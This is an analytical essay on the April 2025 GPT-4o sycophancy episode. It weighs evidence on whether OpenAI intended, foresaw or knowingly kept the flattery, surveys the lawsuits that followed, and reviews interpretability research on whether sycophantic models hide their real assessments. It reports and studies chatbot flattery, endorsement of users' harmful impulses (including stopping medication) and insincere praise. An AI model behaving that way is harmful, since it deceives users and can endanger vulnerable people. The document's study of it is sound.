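Neither account contains direct evidence of whether the people who approved HH understood that it flattered users, which is the most important question for developer intent. Most likely, some staff recognised the problem, but it did not reach the decision-makers in a form that could have stopped the launch. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but it had no such test for sycophancy. Its research on related matters, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of its pre-launch checks.

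### What OpenAI's rules and reaction show

OpenAI can reply that its Model Spec had a rule against flattery before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that the company had recently identified sycophancy as something for ChatGPT to avoid. A company that planned to flatter its users would have had little reason to publish a rule that critics could hold it to.

But a written rule has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some experts were astounded that OpenAI had none in April 2025. The rule is good evidence that OpenAI had no official plan to flatter people, but it doesn't show that the company worked hard to prevent flattery.

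The update's stated aim also supports OpenAI. In its explanation of 29 April, the company said it wanted to make the default personality feel more "intuitive and effective". The Times account offers some independent support, listing intuition among the traits that engineers were trying to improve. But the phrase is vague. Designers might well find a chatbot intuitive if it warmly grasps what the user wants to hear, so the stated aim does not rule out that they wanted more warmth than they admitted.

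OpenAI also reversed the update within days, but on its own this is weak evidence that the company didn't intend the flattery. By that weekend its most vocal users were mocking the chatbot, and a company that had hoped to flatter people discreetly would also have withdrawn a version that embarrassed it.

The staff's actions behind the scenes are more telling. On Monday 28 April, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters, and Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". Several teams reviewed the ingredients of HH to find out what had gone wrong, and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. If they had planned the effect, they would not have needed to search for its cause. This evidence also comes from OpenAI's employees, but they told the same reporters several things that reflect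 badly on the company, so they do not seem to have been protecting it.

The reply makes it unlikely that OpenAI planned the flattery, but it is a much weaker answer to the charge that the company noticed and tolerated it.

### Intended, foreseen, foreseeable or knowingly kept

Critics of OpenAI often conflate four claims: that the company intended the flattery, that it foresaw it, that it could have foreseen it, and that it knowingly kept it. A dentist's work shows how these differ. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees that it may hurt but does not intend the pain, and would be just as satisfied with a painless filling. If the dentist never considered the pain but would have expected it after a moment's thought, the pain was foreseeable but not foreseen. A dentist who keeps drilling after the patient cries out knowingly continues to cause pain, perhaps for a good reason.

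OpenAI intended the flattery if it wanted flattery for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as more daily users. The dentist's test for the first is whether anyone at OpenAI would have been disappointed if HH had brought just as many people back with less praise. Neither account gives any reason to think so. To show that OpenAI used flattery as a means, a critic would need evidence that the people who approved HH believed its flattery was bringing users back. The search for a culprit on the Monday after the launch suggests that they made this connection only later. OpenAI did intend a warm voice and frequent use, and either aim is easy to mistake for an intention to flatter.

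Some people at OpenAI probably foresaw the sycophancy. If the employees' recollections are right, members of the Model Behavior team had noticed the over-the-top validation in HH before its release. This doesn't mean that OpenAI as a company foresaw it, because employees can know things that the company's decision makers don't. Even the staff who noticed may not have expected such a large public reaction, since the company thought the update would be fairly subtle.

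The claim that the sycophancy was foreseeable is the easiest to support. OpenAI had a published rule against sycophancy and had discussed the risk internally, and it could have tested for sycophancy before the launch, as a competitor already did. A careful developer that used users' approval both to train the model and to help choose among candidates would have checked whether the model had become too approving.

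People making the stronger claims often quote Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", referring to the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back. Her concern dated from about 2020, when staff argued over whether to let Replika, an app that offers AI friends, use OpenAI's technology. Her remark is good evidence that people inside the company understood emotional dependence on chatbots years before ChatGPT existed, but not that anyone predicted what HH would do.

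**Knowingly kept.** This claim concerns what OpenAI did after it learned of the flattery, so the evidence lies in the months that followed.

### GPT-4o after the rollback

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI told users on 2 May that they now had a version with "more balanced responses". That was presumably true compared with HH, but OpenAI did not mention that its chief executive had found GG too flattering as well.

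From this point OpenAI knew that the model it kept flattered people. It kept the model for other qualities and apparently regarded the flattery as a fault to repair. It may also have judged GG's flattery to be mild. OpenAI released no sycophancy scores for either version, so the public evidence does not show how the two compared. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the new model as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Switching everybody to such a model at once is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to flatter people. Some users protested that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users.

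OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August is the closest the record comes to showing that the company kept the flattery on purpose. In April the flattery had come with better maths and coding. In August the users who wanted GPT-4o back missed the way it talked to them, and OpenAI restored it knowing what people had said about it. But paying users now had to choose GPT-4o, whereas HH had gone to everyone. The users who wanted it back were also asking for warmth and familiarity, which Cheng and colleagues found to be different from agreement. OpenAI may have been giving in to unhappy customers without caring much which quality they missed.

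Commercial pressure had grown by October. Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could choose personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

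That memo shows that OpenAI treated daily use as a target and at least one senior manager thought the less validating model was a commercial problem. But it dates from six months after HH, when OpenAI had a new model and more competition, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives in April.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app for good on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The claim that OpenAI knowingly kept a flattering model is therefore well supported for the period from late April to August 2025. The claim is weaker for the period from then until February 2026, because only people who had chosen GPT-4o could still use it.

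### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits against OpenAI make the most forceful accusations of company purpose. The parents of a California teenager filed a wrongful-death suit in August 2025, and seven more cases followed within three months. In November 2025, lawyers for the seven newer plaintiffs asked the California courts to handle all eight together. They wrote in their memorandum that every case concerned GPT-4o and deaths or other harms from April 2025 onward.

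The lawyers alleged that these harms resulted from "deliberate design choices" and that OpenAI had designed certain features, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", to make people psychologically dependent. Training on thumbs-up clicks and releasing HH were deliberate design choices, but people can choose a design without wanting all of its effects. The second allegation, that OpenAI built in sycophancy to create dependence, is a claim about purpose, and the evidence made public so far does not establish it.

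HH was fully deployed for only a few days, so much of the conduct at issue in these cases must involve other versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's actions after it learned of the flattery may matter more to the plaintiffs than how it decided to launch HH.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and its case mixes several of the four claims. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT and, in the next sentence, of acting "despite knowing the danger". It also accused Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". Carelessness implies only that the harm was foreseeable, while knowledge implies that OpenAI foresaw it, and wilful conduct comes closer to intent.

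News coverage blurred the same distinctions. The headline of Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI knew of the harm, but the first sentence reports Florida's argument that the company should have known. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* described sycophancy as "a designed feature of GPT-4o", then immediately cited OpenAI's April admission that the model had skewed towards supportive answers. OpenAI said it had not wanted that drift, so the admission does not support the word "designed".

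Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a separate state court complaint for each. The states share lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

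In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleged that OpenAI "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors", which is a claim about purpose. She also alleged "a trained tendency toward agreement", which could be true whatever the company wanted. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also call the harms foreseeable, and that OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

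### Whether the legal claims require intent

Most of the claims could succeed without proof that OpenAI meant its chatbot to flatter anyone. The Florida counts in the table come from Quartz (2026), and the eight states' claims come from Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The last column gives the usual rule in American law, which varies by state.

| Claim | Who makes it | What the plaintiff usually has to show about the company's state of mind |
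|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Florida; the California plaintiffs | Nothing, because the claim concerns how dangerous the product was |
| Failure to warn | The California plaintiffs | That the company knew of the risk or should have known |
| Negligence | Florida | That it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm |
| Deceptive or unfair trade practices | Florida; the eight states | Often nothing beyond the misleading conduct, though penalties can depend on wilfulness |
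| Public nuisance | Florida; the eight states | Differs widely between states |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Florida | That it knew a statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true |
| Breach of a criminal law on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, pleaded as negligence | Four of the first eight California cases | That the aid or encouragement was deliberate |

The fraud claim depends on what OpenAI knew when it described ChatGPT as safe, and the company could have lied about safety without wanting its model to flatter users. The claim of deliberate encouragement comes closest to requiring intent. But it concerns how the chatbot treated someone in danger, and the plaintiffs would also have to persuade a court that a chatbot's replies can count as a deliberate act by the company.

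If a jury found GPT-4o defective, it would be deciding that the model was too dangerous, without deciding whether OpenAI meant it to flatter people. A verdict for OpenAI might rest on other grounds, since the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the company to argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers.

In one California case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy are using the Model Spec against OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o guided her off her prescribed medication before her death in February 2026. IBTimes UK reports that their lawyers contrasted the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which applies whatever the user asks, with its guidance on regulated medical advice, which has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail" and chose not to. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the woman had used a model it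 has since discontinued. The lawyers' argument weakens any defence that relies on the Model Spec alone, because it suggests that OpenAI enforced some of its rules more firmly than others.

### Where the cases stand

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the California cases, which by then numbered twelve, on 3 February 2026, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the plaintiffs in two of the cases opposed it. The judge put all the cases on hold until the courts had assigned a coordination trial judge, and in the meantime barred further challenges to the plaintiffs' claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the same proceeding.

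In a related federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one in state court, but Seeborg found the two different enough to continue side by side. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether GPT-4o had caused the deaths.

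*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Those suits concern whether OpenAI is liable for the attack and have little to do with the April update. The eight states had sued less than two months before *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) described their suits on 4 December as accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put vulnerable users at risk.

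The cases may matter most for the documents they bring out. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated in their memorandum that preparing the first eight for trial would require at least 20 OpenAI staff to testify under oath and the company to produce terabytes of records. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and information about ChatGPT's sycophancy. The Slack channel's messages and the A/B results for HH could show when staff recognised the flattery and whether the people who approved the launch knew about it.

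## The model's own aim as the cause

In its postmortem, OpenAI wrote that the updated GPT-4o "aimed to please the user". Three days earlier, it had called the model's answers "disingenuous" and listed "attempting to be useful or supportive" as a desirable quality of ChatGPT's personality. Read literally, these words imply that the model had a goal of its own.

OpenAI probably did not mean "aimed" literally, since the postmortem's description of training doesn't mention what the model wants. But the word could still be accurate, which would affect how to fix the problem. If HH, the April version, only had a habit of praising people, engineers could train the habit away, but if it wanted to please people, it might look for another way to do so after learning not to praise them.

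### What would have to be true of the model

HH literally "aimed to please" only if it represented, somewhere in its processing, whether the user was or would be pleased, and that representation helped determine what it wrote. HH must also have tended to switch from flattery to something else if that would have pleased the user more. It is not enough that users were pleased, because something can please people without aiming to.

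"Disingenuous" implies that the model had a lower opinion of the user's idea than it expressed. If HH's best assessment of the soggy cereal cafe was that it had potential, its reply was bad advice but not insincere. A simple check would be to present the same plan to the model as a stranger's and ask for the plan's faults. If the model listed serious ones, it could have given a more critical assessment than it did, but this would not prove that it had made that assessment while writing the praise.

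A model could aim to please and have no lower opinion to hide. It could also produce insincere praise without any aim, much as people end letters to companies they dislike with "yours sincerely".

### The argument from successful prediction

The easiest way to defend OpenAI's wording comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what something will do in *True Believers* (1981). Someone taking the physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without looking at its gears. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett claimed that if the intentional stance predicts a system's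 behaviour reliably and in great volume, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and has desires in the same sense.

The intentional stance worked well on HH. Anyone who assumed that ChatGPT wanted to please its users could have guessed roughly how it would reply to the messages about the cereal cafe, the rescued toaster and stopping medication, which nobody could have done in practice by calculating with the model's weights.

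Dennett argued that talk of aims is more than a convenience for people who cannot do the physics. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. HH's compliments also came in many wordings, and a list of the wordings would not show what they had in common.

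But Dennett did not think that a thing has beliefs and desires whenever assuming them gives correct predictions. His example was a lectern, which could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. This adds nothing, because whoever chose that belief and desire already knew that the lectern would stay put. Crediting GPT-4o with a goal therefore requires predictions that a simpler description would not give.

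A plainer description of the published screenshots is that the model opens with praise and endorses whatever the user proposes. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, makes the same kind of substitution for a thermostat. One can say that it does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The second description explains the same behaviour without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. A goal of pleasing people would help explain what HH did only if HH pleased people in ways that a single rule of this kind does not cover.

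Dennett imagined improving a thermostat step by step, giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and the ability to choose its fuel and check the weather stripping. The more ways it has of learning about the temperature and changing it, the harder it becomes to describe it as anything but a system that keeps rooms warm. A chatbot can say an enormous range of things, and it can read what users say about being pleased or annoyed. So GPT-4o was at least the kind of system that could have had the goal of pleasing users, though its behaviour would have to show whether it used that range to please them.

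### What researchers have found inside other models

A system goal requires a representation inside the model, so the most direct evidence would come from interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions, which are patterns of change in these numbers that accompany a particular behaviour. They can then test a direction by steering, which means adding the pattern to the activations while the model is answering and checking whether the behaviour becomes more common.

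In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues used this method to test whether flattery and agreement come from the same source. They gave models sums and simple factual claims, varying whether the user's claim was right and whether the answer praised the user. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that did not.

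In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. The table gives the average effect of steering, in percentage points, on the targeted behaviour and on the other behaviour that changed most.

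| Model | Steered towards | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreeing with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Changing how much the model praised mostly did not change how much it agreed, or the reverse. This counts somewhat against a single aim, since one might expect a wish to please to affect both. However, the researchers may have been changing something downstream of any aim. A single aim could produce praise and agreement through separate mechanisms, and changing one mechanism would reveal little about the aim. Vennemeyer and colleagues also wrote the praise into the examples themselves and had no realistic benchmark for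 praise, so their evidence is stronger for agreement.

Other results suggest that sycophancy comes from something broader than separate habits. Earlier researchers had reduced it by steering with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) instead tested directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not designed to target sycophancy. Selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction on one of Google's Gemma models, and 98% as much on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. So how sycophantic a model is seems to depend partly on the kind of character it is playing. That is closer to a personality than to a separate habit, although a personality need not include a goal.

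*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) comes closest to finding approval-seeking inside a model. The study tested a Gemma-2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure. In each one, the model received either a neutral instruction or an instruction to play a character who agrees for the sake of harmony, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only the text identified the character 57.8% of the time. Inside the model, the three characters were perfectly distinguishable from layer 14 onwards. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour.

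Transcripts alone cannot rule out that HH was seeking approval if an approval-seeking reply can look like any other agreeable reply and still differ inside the model. But the researchers had told the model to play an approval-seeker, so they may have found its representation of that role and not its own motive. When they repeated the test without the characters, using only the pressure of the situation, they still identified the type of sycophancy 96.7% of the time. The situations differed by type, though, so the activations may have reflected the kind of pressure and not the model's reason for giving in to it. Removing the activation directions from runs that were already sycophantic changed the output very little, so the model didn't depend on those directions. Jain and colleagues present the three types as hypotheses and make no psychological claim.

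Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, followed the process in more detail. They chose multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where the correct answer came back. In Llama-3.1-8B, at around layer 12, the user's opinion reached the point in the text where the model forms its answer, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small set of attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion there. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In the other two models they tested, the signal was spread over more heads.

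This mechanism looks more like a bias than a plan. The user's answer enters the calculation early and skews what the model retrieves, apparently without needing a step that takes the user's feelings into account. But Chen and colleagues were not looking for such a step, and they studied wrong answers to science questions, not compliments.

Their work also bears on the word "disingenuous". The heads that carried the opinion held little information about the correct answer, and the later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer retrieved the user's wrong one. This is closer to being misled than to hiding the truth. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer that the model had already given, which fits "disingenuous" better. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues,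 who argue more generally that sycophantic models represent the correct answer internally and then override it. Whether a model can be said to hide its real opinion may therefore depend on the kind of pressure the user applies.

None of this can safely be assumed to hold for GPT-4o. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the internal directions for giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. They nearly coincided in Gemma-3-12B (a similarity of 0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). Models of similar size from different companies can evidently represent the same behaviour differently.

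Researchers also disagree about how useful these directions are. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports no usable direction for caving in to pushback. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that agreement with facts and sycophantic agreement were separable inside the model, but that a steering direction computed from both together did not affect one more than the other.

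Even the positive results mostly concern behaviours. Researchers can use a direction that makes praise more frequent to adjust the amount of praise, but evidence of a goal would be a representation of the user's satisfaction that the model uses to determine whether to praise at all.

### Why training on approval need not create a wish for it

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward is not the optimisation target, meaning that a model trained on a reward does not automatically come to pursue that reward. If he is right, the fact that OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users liked does not show, without internal evidence, that GPT-4o learned to want users to like its answers. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses his claim.

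A reward is applied after the model has answered, and the model does not need to know about it. Training strengthens whatever calculation produced the high-scoring answer, even though that calculation may have had nothing to do with reward. If GPT-4o opened an answer with "What a great question" and the answer scored well, training strengthened its tendency to open that way.

A process can select strongly for a result without producing creatures that want it. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people mostly want food, sex and company, and many use contraception.

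Turner's critics think he goes too far. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the same forum, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of this dispute comes from an ambiguity about whether the target is the training algorithm's or the model's. The training algorithm searches for weights that earn more reward, but it doesn't follow that the finished model searches for answers that do. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the metric used to judge success in training from the state that an agent acts to bring about, and notes that only the acting continues once training stops. HH was in that position after its release, so a thumbs-down on Saturday could not change its weights by Sunday, though a complaint typed into the conversation could still change its next answer.

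A better reply to Turner is that a language model learns a good deal about pleasing people in pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins, because the training text includes a lot of writing about courtiers, salespeople and anxious friends. One of the calculations that produced GPT-4o's answers may have been an estimate of what the user would like to hear, and reinforcement learning would have strengthened it whenever it led to a high score.

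The argument about reward does not rule out that GPT-4o aimed to please users, because pleasing users differs from earning reward. A model that does not pursue high scores could still have learned to pursue something that usually accompanied them. The argument shows only that training on approval does not necessarily produce a model that seeks approval.

Training would most strengthen whichever calculation earned the higher scores. Users differ, so a model that worked out what each one wanted would often score higher than a model that praised everyone. But praise is simple, and if most people like it or don't mind it, a habit of praising would score nearly as high.

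### Tests that separate a habit from a goal

A habit and a goal could have produced the same screenshots, so they can be told apart only by how the model behaves when circumstances change. The table shows the behavior expected from each.

| Change in circumstances | If the model aims to please | If the model has habits of praise and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments are no longer available, for example because an instruction forbids them | It finds another way to please, such as playing down bad news | The compliments stop or slip through, and nothing replaces them |
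| The users have different tastes | A user who enjoys blunt criticism gets blunt criticism | Everyone gets much the same praise |
| The user shows irritation at the praise but does not ask for a change | The praise falls off | The praise continues |

The last test can't include a request for a change, because chatbots learn to follow instructions, and a model that stops complimenting people when told to may only be obeying. For the same reason, OpenAI's change to the system prompt on the Sunday night is poor evidence about the model's goals, though it may still be evidence about causes.

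No single result would be decisive. A model without a goal would pass the test of different tastes if it followed a rule such as "criticise people who ask for criticism", and further rules could cover further cases. But each new rule makes the habit explanation longer, while the goal explanation stays the same length. At some point the goal becomes the better explanation, for the reason Dennett gave in his example of improving a thermostat.

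### What the record from April shows

OpenAI reported that HH flattered users and also fed their doubts, anger, low moods and impulses. A single aim of pleasing people could explain all of these faults, but so could a habit of endorsing whatever users bring to the conversation. Only urging impulsive actions seems to go beyond endorsement, and OpenAI gave no examples that would show whether users had suggested the actions themselves. Nobody has reported an experiment that blocked HH's usual forms of flattery to see whether others appeared.

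In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out that a skilled human flatterer adapts to the other person's personality and rank, steers the conversation towards subjects that allow a compliment, and may endorse an opinion before the other person has finished giving it. They describe chatbots as mostly reactive, applying the same statistical tendencies to every topic and user. This matches the screenshots from April, in which very different people received very similar congratulations. But their comparison is conceptual and includes no measurements, and they assume from the start that AI systems have no goals, so the article is not independent evidence that HH had none.

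OpenAI said that memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This could be evidence that the model aimed to please users, since knowing more about a user would help it tailor its flattery. But memory would also increase sycophancy in a model that had no such aim and merely agreed with whatever opinions it found in it.

In the best-known case from April, a user pointed out ChatGPT's flattery, and ChatGPT congratulated him on his self-awareness. A model that wanted to please him would presumably have stopped flattering him. The reply looks like a habit of praising users' remarks, even when the remark is a complaint about praise.

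Someone who thinks the model was trying to please him can answer that it tailored the reply to him but misread him. A host who keeps refilling a full guest's plate is still trying to please. On this view, the compliment was a reasonable guess, because people who notice flattery may enjoy hearing that they are perceptive.

Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs help to judge this answer. He says that by default we should credit a system with the relevant truths its experience has made available to it, and that we must explain the origin of any false belief we attribute to it. HH had the man's complaint in front of it, so the defender must explain why it would still believe that he wanted praise. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsement highly without recognising it as flattery, so one plausible explanation is that a model trained on such ratings might have learned that people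 like flattery more than they admit.

This explanation keeps the goal, but only by making it fit either outcome. If the praise had stopped, that would have shown that the model wanted to please, and because it continued, the model must have been mistaken about what pleases. This is close to explaining a lectern's behavior by choosing beliefs and desires to fit it. The misreading explanation deserves to be taken seriously only if it makes a prediction of its own, for example that HH would have stopped after several clear and sincere complaints, as the host eventually does.

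There is more evidence from later in 2025, but it concerns other versions of ChatGPT. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments collected from July to December 2025. One user complained that every answer to his technical questions opened with lavish praise. Another, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that it supported them anyway.

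A habit would produce praise at the start of every answer, whatever the question. But the first user wrote that he screamed "inside" after each response, and if he kept his annoyance to himself, the model could not have known about it. The second may never have made it clear that he wanted criticism. Noshin and colleagues also found their posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the posts are unlikely to include people whom ChatGPT had judged correctly.

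The evidence fits a set of habits slightly better than a goal. The model flattered everyone in much the same way, and in the one well-known case where a user objected, it responded with more flattery. The difference is small because nobody designed these exchanges to distinguish habits from a goal, and the screenshots are a skewed sample.

### The missing internal analysis

Examining HH's internals might settle the matter, but no such examination seems to be public. OpenAI's two accounts describe training, testing and the launch decision, but not the model's internals. The interpretability studies used models whose weights anyone can download. The closest of these to GPT-4o was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in which Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same separation between praise and the two kinds of agreement. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on HH because OpenAI has not released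 GPT-4o's weights, though the company may have done similar work on HH privately.

If OpenAI still has HH, its researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether the user seems pleased or annoyed, using conversations in which no one mentions flattery. They could then shift the activations towards "annoyed" without changing the user's words. HH should go on praising if it had only a habit of praise, but if it was trying to please, it should change its approach, and try something other than flattery with a user who seemed impossible to flatter.

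## How much of the change the ratings signal explains

Whether out of habit or to please them, HH flattered people more than its predecessor, GG, did. In its postmortem, OpenAI attributes the increase to several changes that it made together, including the user-ratings signal. Because that signal was new in April, it might explain some or all of the increase, but it cannot explain why GG already flattered people.

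### Flattery in earlier versions

No one has published a measurement of GG's flattery, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions that Altman called too sycophantic. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* also reports that the version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic.

The problem may be older than GG. OpenAI released GG in late March, so some of the emails Altman received that month from people who felt deeply understood by ChatGPT may describe conversations with an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame a series of updates in early 2025 for making ChatGPT act like a friend.

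Users' preferences could also have shaped those earlier versions in another way. The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The report does not say when this began. If it began before 2025, GPT-4o was learning from users' approval well before the April signal existed.

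OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. On 29 April OpenAI described them as a normal part of training, but on 2 May it said the update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on them. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI had not trained on the ratings in this way before, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if the ratings had previously been used in a smaller or less direct way, such as to help engineers choose training examples. In that case, comparing HH with GG would understate how much users' ratings had affected GPT-4o overall.

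### What the change of system prompt shows

OpenAI's first fix was a new system prompt. The old prompt told the model to match the user's vibe, "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and show genuine curiosity. The new one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly", stay professional and avoid flattery. OpenAI therefore removed an instruction to imitate the user and added one to avoid flattery at the same time.

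OpenAI gave no figures for how much the new prompt helped. Even a large improvement would not show that the old wording had caused the flattery, because an instruction against flattery could suppress it whatever the cause.

The old wording was apparently in the prompt long before the jump in April, but it could still have made the jump worse. An instruction to match the user's vibe might have had little effect on GG but a strong effect on a model trained harder on users' approval. OpenAI did not explain how it ruled out the phrase as the cause.

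If the new prompt did help, HH could still give plainer answers, and the update had only made them less common. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts this, since that kind of training changes how often a model gives each answer it could already give. It also means any estimate of the signal's effect depends on the prompt used to measure it.

### Memory and personalisation

OpenAI said only that memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse "in some cases". Memory could have contributed to the April episode in two ways. The update included changes meant to make better use of memory, which may have altered how the model responded to what it knew about a user. ChatGPT had also recently become able to draw on earlier conversations, a feature Willison was already suspicious of.

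One exchange from April shows how hard it is to tell from a screenshot whether memory affected a reply. A user asked ChatGPT whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. It answered that he might be closer to that than he realised, "based on everything I've seen from you". ChatGPT may have been using stored information about him, or it may have written a stock phrase it could have given anyone.

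Researchers have since directly studied how information about a user affects sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which a user's stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that shouldn't depend on them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American college students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without these conversations as context, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

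A short profile of the user, like the summaries that chatbots store as memories, raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, although the full conversations did, and neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. So memory's effect depends on the model, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement that memory makes sycophancy worse "in some cases".

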